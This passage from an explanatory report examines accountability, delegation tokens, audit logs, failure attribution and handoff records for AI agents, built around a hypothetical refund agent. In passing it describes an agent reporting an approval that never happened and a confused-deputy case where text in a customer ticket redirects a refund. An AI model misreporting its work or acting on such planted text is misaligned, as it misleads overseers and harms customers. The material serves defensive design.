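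It has been less clear how much checking a senior manager must do. A parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A review for the FCA left the regime unchanged, and A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the regulator to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

The regime also assigns whole areas of a business, so a bank would still need something like the refund table underneath it.

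Some evidence suggests that the regime changed behaviour. In the PRA's survey of banks and insurers, 94 per cent of the senior managers who replied said that the regime had brought meaningful improvements across the industry. The PRA urges caution about this figure because it comes from regulated people answering their regulator. An independent survey of bank staff is more persuasive. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. But the survey covered a changing group of employees and had no comparison with other industries, so the regime may not explain the rise.

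Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry for *Accountability in UK Financial Services*. Several said managers made decisions more conscientiously and kept better records of how they reached them. Others said managers called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. Mondaq reports that a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers also found banks had become more cautious. Caution is welcome in a bank that was taking too many risks, but a payments manager who answers for wrong refunds and not for late ones will be tempted to hold every refund. The retailer can reduce that temptation by making her answer for delays too.

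Eight years after the regime began, Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought it had made little difference to recruitment, though some people had expected it to deter candidates. When it began, legal and compliance experts said that bankers were avoiding senior jobs or playing down their own importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*.

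Senior managers seem to have faced little threat of punishment. In about four and a half years, firms sent the PRA only 16 reports of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking its conduct rules, although the regime covered about 7,850 senior posts. Firms cut people's pay after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA couldn't show that the regime had added to these cuts. If behaviour improved, the more likely cause is that people knew in advance which problems they were responsible for. Some firms told the PRA that the regime had led to better handovers between senior staff.

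This evidence suggests that naming people makes them take more care and write more down, but none of it shows that firms with clearer responsibilities had fewer failures.

### Blame without control

A named owner may get the blame for something they couldn't have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

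One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Public accounts focused on the serious mistakes they made. Elish pointed out that years of relying on automation had helped put them in that position. Amazon's description of the Kiro incident as "user error" also focuses on human error.

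The payments manager could easily end up in the same position, because she doesn't run the agent and can't read 2,000 tickets a day. If the retailer puts her name in the table and changes nothing else, it has mostly just chosen whom to blame.

This is a good reason to give ownership only to people with real power, and to let people refuse it if they lack that power. Before she accepts, the payments manager should have a tool that compares names, a way to hold suspicious payments and enough staff to review them. After an error, the retailer should ask whether she could have stopped it with the information and time she had. If she couldn't, whoever set up the job that way should explain why. The British regime uses a similar test. Its senior managers have to take reasonable steps but don't have to guarantee the outcome.

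But an employee may not feel free to turn down a role her boss has given her. So the finance director should sign for the staffing and the tools, to record who decided they were adequate.

### A theorem about responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more radical claim: when agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet the usual conditions. They model a group of people and AI agents and divide responsibility for each kind of outcome into shares. They set four conditions:

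- Only participants who affect the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- At least one participant must have more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem also assumes that the group contains a feedback loop in which people and AI agents influence one another, and that this loop settles into one stable pattern instead of escalating. Each agent's behaviour must be a mixture of what its human supervisor would approve and a policy of its own. Participants must be able to foresee an outcome if, and only if, they can affect it.

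Tibebu and Shemtaga measure two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1: how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. They multiply the two for each agent in the loop and take the lowest product, which we can call A.

The proof is short. Nobody in the loop, they argue, can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, because part of what the agents do is hidden from everyone else. By the second condition, nobody's share can exceed 1 − A either. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares add up to at most n × (1 − A). When that is less than 1, some responsibility is left over, and people outside the loop can't take it because they didn't affect the outcome. This happens whenever:

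A > 1 − 1/n

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each member can carry at most 0.3 of the responsibility. That adds up to 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits or oversight boards don't help unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

The refund agent isn't in such a loop. It takes a ticket, sends a payment request and moves on, and Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that responsibility can always be divided in systems without loops. If the agent adjusted its requests in response to the payments manager's rejections, the two would form a loop with a threshold of 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest stopping agents from adapting to reviewers within the same round of decisions, which is easy and worth doing anyway.

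The weakest step is the limit on foresight. People can often predict a kind of outcome from its past frequency, without knowing what an agent believes. If the refund agent makes independent mistakes on one ticket in a thousand, the chance of at least one wrong refund in a day of 2,000 tickets is about 86 per cent. The payments manager can foresee this even if the agent is opaque, so high autonomy alone doesn't keep foresight below 1 − A.

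The second condition is also odd as an account of responsibility. Under it, somebody who knowingly takes a one-in-a-hundred risk with other people's money could carry at most 1 per cent of the responsibility when it goes wrong, which few courts or employers would accept.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and it held in all of them. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet measured A for a company's real agents.

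Reid and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by attaching accountability to roles in advance instead of looking for one decisive actor afterwards. Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate this suggestion and point out that appointing a human overseer who has no effect on the outcome breaks the first two conditions. That criticism is fair for a figurehead, but an action owner who can hold a payment does affect the outcome and so meets the first condition.

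The second condition may still fail, because the payments manager will sometimes answer for a payment she couldn't have predicted. Whether that's fair depends on what she has to do to answer for it. If she held every payment the rules required her to hold and the money still went to a stranger, the retailer can reasonably expect her to explain the loss and start putting it right, but shouldn't dismiss her for it.

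## Recording who authorised an action and who carried it out

The payments manager may own the wrong refund and still be unable to find out who caused it. The payment tool's log might show that an account called "refund-service" paid out 4,800 dollars at 14:02. That entry is accurate, but she may have no way to trace the account to a person.

One reason is shared credentials. If several agents and scripts use the same login, the log shows the same name for all of them. The PocketOS token had this weakness because any software that found the file containing it could use it.

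An agent may also serve many people under one identity. The refund agent works for everyone on the support team, so its name on a payment doesn't show whose instructions it was following. If it keeps notes between tickets, material from one person's case can end up in another's. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this happened without any attacker.

Sometimes the company no longer knows who owns the agent, perhaps because the developer who set up the account has left. Some agents also sign in as a person. If an agent makes a payment using a support worker's login, the log will show that she made it.

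### Delegated access, step by step

With delegated access, the agent acts for a person but keeps its own identity. This usually relies on OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use another with limited permissions and without the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another as work is passed along.

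Suppose the retailer has split the refund job in two. The refund agent decides what the customer is owed, then starts a sub-agent to make the payment.

1. Dana, a support worker, signs in. The retailer's authorisation server, which issues tokens, provides one that identifies her.
2. The refund agent sends the server Dana's token and its own. The server checks both, and checks that this agent may act for her. It returns a token with Dana as the subject and the refund agent as the actor.
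3. The sub-agent exchanges that token for a narrower one, which works only at the payment tool, only for refunds and only for one minute.
4. The sub-agent sends its payment request with the new token. Before paying, the tool checks that the token is genuine, current, meant for this tool and valid for refunds, and that the sub-agent may use it.

The main contents of the final token might look like this:

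```json
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
  "aud": "payment-tool",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "create-refund",
  "exp": 1796479380,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "refund-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, "aud" identifies the system it's meant for, and "exp" gives its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the previous one. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost.

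The agent also works at night, when Dana is asleep. The standard allows a refresh token, which lets software keep working after the person has gone, but then the night's refunds would all be recorded under her name. The record would be more accurate if it made the agent the subject and named the manager who approved it to run unattended.

The standard has no field for the action owner either. Dana set the agent to work, but the payments manager owns the payment, so the log should also record that role and who held it at the time.

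### What the earlier names prove

This token establishes that the server listed the refund agent as an earlier actor, but not much more. Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only", so the payment tool must use only the top-level fields and the current actor to decide whether to allow a request. If the retailer suspends the refund agent, the tool isn't supposed to reject the sub-agent's payment because the token lists the suspended agent as an earlier actor.

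The standard also provides no cryptographic proof of the path a request took, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a proposal to extend it. The server's signature on a token shows the tool that the server wrote the list of names, but not whether the refund agent agreed to the exchange or whether the list leaves somebody out. A server can also issue tokens that list no actors, and the standard doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges a token twice should appear twice.

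All of these checks would have let the wrong refund through. Dana worked there, the sub-agent had permission to make refunds, and the token didn't mention the account number. But each service can define its own permissions, so the retailer could issue a token for one refund, on one order, to one account. That token would have stopped the payment if its account number came from the retailer's records and not from the agent.

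### When valid permissions do the wrong thing

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The customer can't operate the payment tool, but the agent can, and text in the customer's ticket determined where the money went. Ash, the agent that reset its owner's email at a stranger's request, made the same kind of mistake. Checking the agent's permissions doesn't catch this, because the agent has the permissions it needs. Somebody has to check what the requester is entitled to. The customer is entitled to 4,800 dollars, but not to have it sent to any account that appears in the ticket.

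Another failure can occur when somebody stops an agent but its sub-agents keep running. Each exchange in the standard is a one-off event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Some systems pass on a cancellation, but Jones and colleagues leave that to whoever builds them. The payments manager could switch off the refund agent and see that it had stopped, while the sub-agent kept working through its queue.

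Narrower authority limits the damage in both cases. An agent should ask for a separate token for each job, because a token that covers several permissions at several systems grants every combination of them. If the refund agent asks for one token to read and write at both the order database and the payment tool, it can change orders, even if no one intended that.

Time limits on tokens restrict what a sub-agent can do after its supervisor stops. At 2,000 refunds a day, spread evenly, the agent makes one about every 43 seconds. A sub-agent left with a one-minute token could make one or two more refunds, while a 30-minute token would allow about 40.

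Short-lived tokens only help if the sub-agent can't keep renewing them. The authorisation server therefore needs a record of which agent started which, so that stopping the refund agent also ends renewals for every sub-agent below it. The sub-agents should also receive a stop command, and the payment tool should drop requests still in its queue.

The remaining remedy is a fresh check just before each action, which can cover things a token leaves out, such as whether Dana still works there or whether somebody has frozen refunds. Nian and colleagues report on a tool that intercepts an agent's requests and allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, stopped all 48 attacks they had assembled and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless requests. At the same rate, the retailer would hold 24 good refunds a day. At two minutes each, someone would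 need about 48 minutes to clear them. That seems manageable, but Nian's group was testing its own tool, and the harmless requests were things like database queries and file reads, so the rate for refunds could be quite different.

### Reconstructing what happened

After a failure, the payments manager needs to know more than who was involved. Nian and colleagues say a sound audit must establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

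A log can contain many details and still lack the one field needed to check a rule. For example, if the retailer requires account numbers to come from the customer's file, but the log doesn't record where the agent got the number, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. So the retailer should write its rules first and then work out which fields it needs to check them.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) also notes that a log can show that a person stepped in without showing whether they exercised real judgement. Solozobov argues that evidence becomes fragmented when agents delegate work across company interfaces. His framework divides the evidence behind a decision into six kinds. A simple rule-based system can record five of them in full by design, but he concludes that systems of agents can record none. His conclusion rests on conceptual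 analysis rather than measurement. It seems too pessimistic for a retailer that runs its own authorisation server and payment tool, but it is closer to the truth for what happens inside the vendors' systems.

The log should also be hard to alter. Each entry can include a hash, a short code computed from that entry and the one before it, so that if someone later changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. Digital signatures also let an outsider verify the record. Both need to be in place before an incident, because they can't reveal edits made before they were added.

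Even the interception tool, which signs its records, recorded the program that made each request more reliably than the people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues propose two measures for this, both of which start with whoever carried out an action, trace the delegation chain (the sequence of people, agents and tools through which the task and its authority passed) back towards the principal, and stop at the first gap.

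Attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth = total number of participants recovered ÷ all relevant actions

The table applies them to a refund with five steps, where the log doesn't record which agent started the sub-agent.

| Step | Participants, traced back to Dana | Full length | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana puts the agent to work | Dana | 1 | 1 |
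| The refund agent approves the refund | Refund agent, Dana | 2 | 2 |
| The sub-agent requests the payment | Sub-agent, refund agent, Dana | 3 | 1 |
| The payment tool accepts the request | Payment tool, sub-agent, refund agent, Dana | 4 | 2 |
| The bank connection sends the money | Bank connection, payment tool, sub-agent, refund agent, Dana | 5 | 3 |

The log recovers the whole chain for two steps out of five, so completeness is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Depth is (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 5 = 1.8, compared with 3 for a perfect log. One missing link leaves the chain incomplete for every later step, including the final payment, which matters most. For that payment alone, completeness is 0 and depth is 3 out of a possible 5.

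Completeness and depth can move in opposite directions. If the gap were between the refund agent and Dana instead, completeness would fall to 0.2 while depth would rise to 2.2. The log would recover more participants on average but would identify the person only for her own first step. Completeness is therefore the better target, and Nian and colleagues also treat depth as secondary.

Calculating either number requires comparing the broken log with the true chain, so the retailer would have to run test refunds whose chains it already knows. Nian and colleagues haven't yet fully audited a working system, and they don't suggest what score is good enough.

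### How well software finds the faulty step

A complete log shows who took part, but somebody still has to work out where things went wrong. Researchers have tried to automate this form of causal attribution, and they often test their methods on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts marked the agent at fault and the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

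In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent fetched the right table at step 12, another made the decisive error at step 16 by overlooking a film in that table, and the wrong total appeared at step 19.

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask it what caused the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compare this with their own method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method traces how an error spreads from step to step and looks for agents stuck in loops. They report separate results for the 58 runs from a hand-built system and the 126 from automatically generated ones. Deng and colleagues also map which steps relied on which earlier ones, but they combine the two sets of runs.

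| Method | Runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | Hand-built | 48% | 5% |
| Whole log at once | Generated | 60% | 16% |
| Liao and colleagues | Hand-built | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues | Generated | 67% | 50% |
| Deng and colleagues | All 184 | 72% | 53% |

On the generated runs, the simplest method found the exact step less often than random guessing, which was right 19 per cent of the time. The best of these results, 53 per cent, is a large improvement. Most of the improvement seems to come from the method, because the same recent model found the exact step in only 18 per cent of runs when Deng and colleagues gave it the whole log at once. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried five models with their own method and found no clear sign that more capable models did better.

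Deng and colleagues reported much higher scores on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. They found the exact step in 80 per cent of 300 text runs, and the right agent in 85 per cent of the 89 runs that counted for that measure. The benchmark's developers made its 12,326 failed runs by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. This makes the right answer certain, but an inserted error may stand out in ways a natural one doesn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that can give the error away. It also found that, on another benchmark with both inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier reading one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall only because its better results on inserted errors made up for worse results on natural ones.

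The 53 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to real failures, though still a rough one. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that Who&When is small and covers a limited range of agents and tasks. The logs in Who&When are also complete, while the evidence about the refund is spread across the ticket system, the payment tool and a bank.

Deng and colleagues' method is wrong almost half the time, so it shouldn't decide whom to blame. It could still save an investigator time, because its answer was within three steps of the right one in 72 per cent of runs. Finding the right agent is less useful to the retailer, which has only two agents.

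### Failures with no single decisive step

The benchmark allows only one answer for each failure, but a run can contain several mistakes where correcting any one would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and follow the benchmark in choosing the earliest mistake.

For the refund, that rule would probably identify the moment the model chose the wrong account number. It couldn't identify the missing name comparison in finance's payment tool, because a check that nobody built leaves no log entry. A retailer that relied on the result would correct the agent and leave the tool unchanged.

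There may also be no decisive step. Suppose the agent picks the wrong account number and, separately, a fault in the payment tool sends every refund to the previous customer. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave the customer unpaid, so neither is decisive, although both need fixing. Where several agents influence one another, Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the network of influences instead of a single chain.

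People don't always agree on the answer either. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each failed run. At least two of them agreed in 98 per cent of runs on a customer-service benchmark and 92 per cent on a software one. Those rates are high, but two out of three is a lenient standard, and about one software failure in twelve still didn't meet it.

Software does much worse when there are several causes to find. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 runs from telecoms work in which a user had complained, and marked one or more root causes in each. Their method found at least one true cause in 47 per cent of the runs. On average, it found 36 per cent of the causes, and only 20 per cent of the steps it flagged were causes. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was 23 per cent.

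*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the assumption that a failure has a single cause and has models list several steps, with a reason and a better action for each. This list would probably be more useful to the payments manager than one confident answer, since she needs to know everything worth fixing.

Another option is to rerun the case. *CARE* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents in production, recommends changing the model, its instructions and the tool one at a time where that's feasible. The retailer could replay the ticket in a test system that can't move money, adding an instruction to use only the account on file. If the agent then gets the number right almost every time, the old instructions were at least part of the cause. The retailer should run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same ticket.

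When the reruns don't isolate a cause, *CARE* labels the case as having multiple or unknown causes. This is better than forcing an answer, because a company that wrongly blames the model may train it to work around a broken tool.

### Standards still in draft

Since January 2020, token exchange has been a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The proposed extensions to it for agents are much less settled. In the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that there's still no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token, or to mark what kind of actor it is.

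*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check a delegation chain, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. The contributors work at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, so there is some demand for this. But both documents are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and they expire after six months unless somebody renews them.

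In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments. The paper is a plan for a project and sets no requirements.

The retailer can record its own side without waiting for any of this. All its exchanges pass through one authorisation server, which can log each exchange and who asked for it. The gaps in the standards matter more when a request moves to a vendor or a bank with its own server. Until those gaps are closed, the companies could at least agree to log the same reference number for each refund, so that an investigator can match their records.

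### What full records cost in privacy

A complete record of the wrong refund would contain the customer's messages, a stranger's bank details and the name of Dana, the support worker behind everything the agent did that day. Copying the pasted email into a log would expose the stranger's details to more people. Recording Dana's name with each action would let a manager watch her work far more closely than she might expect.

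Jones and colleagues advise putting only necessary data in a token, and in some cases using a pseudonym instead of a name. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed logs can conflict with data protection law, and they haven't established which privacy methods would still leave records good enough for an audit.

The retailer could log a staff number, a ticket reference, the last four digits of the account number and a note that the account number came from a pasted email. The email would stay in the ticket system, where fewer people can see it, until the retailer deletes it. That would be enough to trace most wrong refunds. But once the email is deleted, nobody can rerun the ticket or check whether the note was right, so the retailer shouldn't delete it before customers have had a reasonable time to notice that their money never arrived.

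## Handing work from one agent or team to the next

Whoever has to act next needs a handoff record that lists the task, what remains to be done and who is now responsible for it. This record is shorter than a log, which is useful for investigating after something has gone wrong.

The retailer's ownership table lists a refunds manager and a payments manager, but it doesn't specify when a particular refund passes from one to the other. In the chair case, nobody in finance agreed to take anything over.

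### The handoff record

A handoff record for agents can take most of its fields from I-PASS, a protocol hospitals use for patient handoffs. The right-hand column shows what the record should have contained before any money went out.

| Field | Origin | Entry for the chair refund |
|---|---|---|
| Task and purpose | I-PASS patient summary | Refund 4,800 dollars to the customer for returned office chairs. |
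| Risk and reversibility | I-PASS illness severity, with reversibility added | High. Once the money leaves, getting it back depends on the bank and the recipient. |
| Current state | I-PASS patient summary | On hold. The chairs have arrived and the refund is due. The account number comes from an email pasted into the ticket, and nobody has verified it. |
| Actions still to do | I-PASS action list | Confirm the account with the customer, pay, and tell support. |
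| Limits of authority | New | One payment of up to 4,800 dollars, only to an account in the customer's name. The agent can't lift the hold. |
| What to do if conditions change | I-PASS contingency plans | If the names don't match, keep the hold and telephone the customer. If the customer disputes the amount, return the case to support. |
| Current owner | New | Refunds manager |
| Next owner | New | Payments manager |

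The remaining I-PASS element, in which the receiver repeats the main points, has no field because it is part of the exchange between sender and receiver.

Agents have no rota showing who is responsible, so the handoff record has to name the owner. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting up the work. They want stricter controls on tasks whose effects can't be undone, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider. Risk and reversibility need separate ratings, because a mistaken $40 refund does little damage but is just as hard to reverse.

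The retailer's software should fill in some of the eight entries so that the agent has fewer to get wrong. The software can copy the amount from the order and both owners from the ownership table.

Reid and colleagues use an invented travel booking to show why it is useful to make missing information visible. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. When the chatbot sends a form instead, both fields are empty, so the booking agent stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor.

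### Acceptance, step by step

Sending the record shouldn't by itself move ownership. The retailer can treat each handoff as an offer:

1. The sender proposes. Support's system creates the record, gives it a number and marks it "proposed".
2. The receiver checks the fields. Software rejects missing entries and compares the amount with the order, then a person or an agent reads the rest for sense.
3. The receiver restates the task, including what would stop it from going ahead. For the chairs, that might be: "I'll confirm the account with the customer, and I won't pay if it's in another name."
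4. The sender compares the restatement with the record and corrects any mistake.
5. The receiver accepts, or refuses and gives a reason.
6. On acceptance, the system changes the owner and records the time, the role and the person who holds it.

The refunds manager keeps the case until the last step, and the payment tool won't pay before then. If finance refuses because the record is incomplete, support can correct it and propose again.

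The teaching hospital's rule, which made ward teams responsible as soon as an admission order went in, prevents a busy receiver from avoiding work by not answering. Under the acceptance rule, a receiver who never answers leaves the sender with work it can't finish. But the sender at least knows about the case, and an escalation rule can deal with a receiver who misses the deadline.

Most of the difficulty lies in what happens when the exchange doesn't go to plan.

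| What happens | Who owns the refund | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Finance doesn't answer, or opens the record and does nothing | Refunds manager | Keeps the payment on hold until the deadline, then escalates |
| The payments manager and her deputy both accept | Whichever of them accepted first | Shows the other who has it |
| The same acceptance arrives twice | No change | Confirms it again, without a second payment |
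| Support changes the record after proposing it | Refunds manager | Cancels the offer and issues a new version |
| Finance accepts an out-of-date version | Refunds manager | Rejects the acceptance and shows the new version |

Duplicate acceptance is the most dangerous of these because it can lead to two payments. The system should check that the case is still open and change its owner in a single operation, so that two people can't both accept it. Each payment should also carry the refund's reference number so that the payment tool can reject a second payment for the same refund. Two companies usually have no shared system to settle who owns a case, so their contract should specify whose register is authoritative.

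Suppose finance uses an agent to receive refund tasks. The agent can check the fields and restate the task, but it accepts on behalf of the payments manager. The manager owns the payment and decides in advance what the agent may accept. The system should reject an acceptance from any agent that isn't accepting on behalf of a human role.

Accepting refunds in advance also keeps her workload manageable. She might accept every refund under 500 dollars that goes to an account already on the customer's file, and let software check each refund against those conditions. If 2 per cent of the 2,000 daily refunds didn't meet them, she would have 40 to review, which would take about 80 minutes at two minutes each.

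Tomašev and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may be less likely to challenge or reject a request. They warn that each agent in a long chain could act as an "unthinking router". Software, rather than an agent, should therefore reject any request that can be refused without judgement, such as one involving an unverified account.

An agent's report of an approval doesn't count as acceptance either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. In one contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent on its team found no record of any approval. Lead agents also routinely submitted finished work before the agents they had consulted replied. So the retailer's system should change the owner only when an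 authorised account accepts the work.

### How often agents fail one another

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in teams of language-model agents. Experts analysed records of 150 runs and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The experts agreed closely (kappa = 0.88). The researchers also built a language-model judge that agreed well with the human labels, and collected more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven systems.

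*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports one breakdown in which poor specification and system design accounted for about 42 per cent of failures, misalignment between agents for about 37 per cent, and poor checking or stopping at the wrong time for the rest. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that giving agents clear roles reduces design failures, but misalignment persists. It adds that agents often exchange messages successfully and still fail to combine what each of them knows.

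The 37 per cent figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how many tasks failed. It also covers more than lost information. The forms Reid and colleagues list are withholding information, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, and acting against one's own stated reasoning. A handoff record could help with the first two, but probably not much with the last.

The classification also omits many failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with failures that developers reported on GitHub and finds that 63 per cent belong to types missing from the classification. Misalignment between agents would probably make up a smaller share of failures if those types were included.

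### Free text and structured messages

If agents only have to copy facts, the message format matters little with a strong model. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs containing twelve facts through six handoffs in five formats, including prose and JSON, a standard format of labelled fields. A strong model kept at least 97 per cent of the facts in every format. When told to write prose and repeat every name and number exactly, it kept all the facts and used fewer words than with JSON.

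A much smaller model kept between 61 and 82 per cent of the facts. It lost a fifth of them when it first put them into JSON, but very few after that. With prose, it wrote well and precisely at first, then lost facts steadily. So a company that uses cheap models for routine steps has more reason to care about format.

Most handoffs shorten the information they pass on, which is harder than copying it. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise conversations that contained facts and limits on their use, such as "for the coordinator only". When GPT-5-mini's summaries were cut to 25 words, they still preserved the facts almost perfectly, but their score for preserving the limits fell from 0.95 to 0.69, where 1 means every limit came through intact.

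The wording of a limit mattered too. When the handoff included advice to "use discretion" with a sensitive fact, the next agent disclosed it in 35 of 48 tests, compared with 2 of 48 when the handoff included an instruction not to disclose it. A field listing who could see each fact prevented every leak in 48 tests, but when the researchers deliberately filled it in wrongly, the agent leaked the fact in 44. For the refund, these results favour "pay only to an account in the customer's name" over "take care with the account number". They also suggest that a wrong entry is about as bad as no entry.

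A handoff can also mention a limit but no longer present it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a reviewer had correctly spotted an obstacle, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and an agent that saw only the handoff chose what to do. Handoffs that left the approval for someone later to resolve weakened the requirement in 77 per cent of cases, and the next agent did something forbidden in 61 per cent. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement in 97 per cent of cases, but in only 28 per cent when the summaries kept a fixed set of fields.

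Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged handoffs that had led to forbidden actions 85 per cent of the time. They restored four items: a label telling the agent to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell to zero. It was 7 per cent when they left out the stop label, but stayed at zero when they left out any one of the other three items, including the person who could resolve the condition.

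This is a good reason to begin the current-state field with "On hold". It's also a mild reason not to expect too much from the owner fields, which may not change what the next agent does. They still matter because someone has to give the missing approval. The effect sizes depend partly on the set-up, since the researchers told the acting agent to obey explicit stops but not to let mere caveats block it.

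Labelled fields alone may do little, according to *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used 48 invented business requests with two mandatory requirements each. One agent read the request and briefed the others, and a final agent made the decision. In one version, the first agent listed each requirement with an exact quotation and a condition that code could test. The code then tested the final decision, allowed one repair, and blocked the decision if it still failed. The table shows the results with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and no attacker.

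| Handoff | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | Took no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| JSON fields | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Requirements that code checks | 23 | 7 | 18 |

JSON made little difference. The code check prevented most of the bad decisions, but mainly by turning them into refusals, which somebody would then have to deal with. Its main weakness, shown by the seven bad decisions that got through, is that it can only test the requirements on the list. The first agent had captured about 85 per cent of the requirements correctly. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no decision broke a requirement.

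Not every model benefited. With gpt-oss-20b, JSON fields alone led to only one bad decision in 36 tasks, and adding the code check reduced the number of correct results by 12. A company should test its own agents before adding such a check everywhere, and may want it only for actions it can't undo.

Newer models still lose something at a handoff, though less than older ones. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares a chain of agents that pass on what they have learned with a single agent that keeps its memory. On a scale from 0 to 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 in the chain and 4.57 with its own memory. An agent working alone with neither averaged 2.21, so the handoffs preserved about four-fifths of the benefit of experience. For the retailer, the easiest improvement may be to have fewer handoffs.

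### How small losses add up

Suppose a task passes through four handoffs, and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing a fact that the last agent needs. These are illustrative numbers. The chance that the fact gets through all four is 0.95 multiplied by itself four times, or about 0.815, so the loss affects 18.5 per cent of tasks:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

Now add a check at each handoff that catches four losses in five. The chance of an uncaught loss falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the share of affected tasks falls to about 3.9 per cent:

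1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039

Out of 2,000 such tasks, about 371 would lose the fact without the check and 79 with it.

This assumes that every handoff is equally risky, that no later agent recovers the fact, and that a loss at one handoff doesn't make a loss at another more likely. The last assumption may well be wrong for agents that share a model, because they may all tend to drop the same kind of fact. Fewer tasks would then be affected overall. If all the agents would drop exactly the same facts, the figure without checks would be 5 per cent instead of 18.5. But the losses would fall on the same sort of task each time, perhaps every refund with a pasted email.

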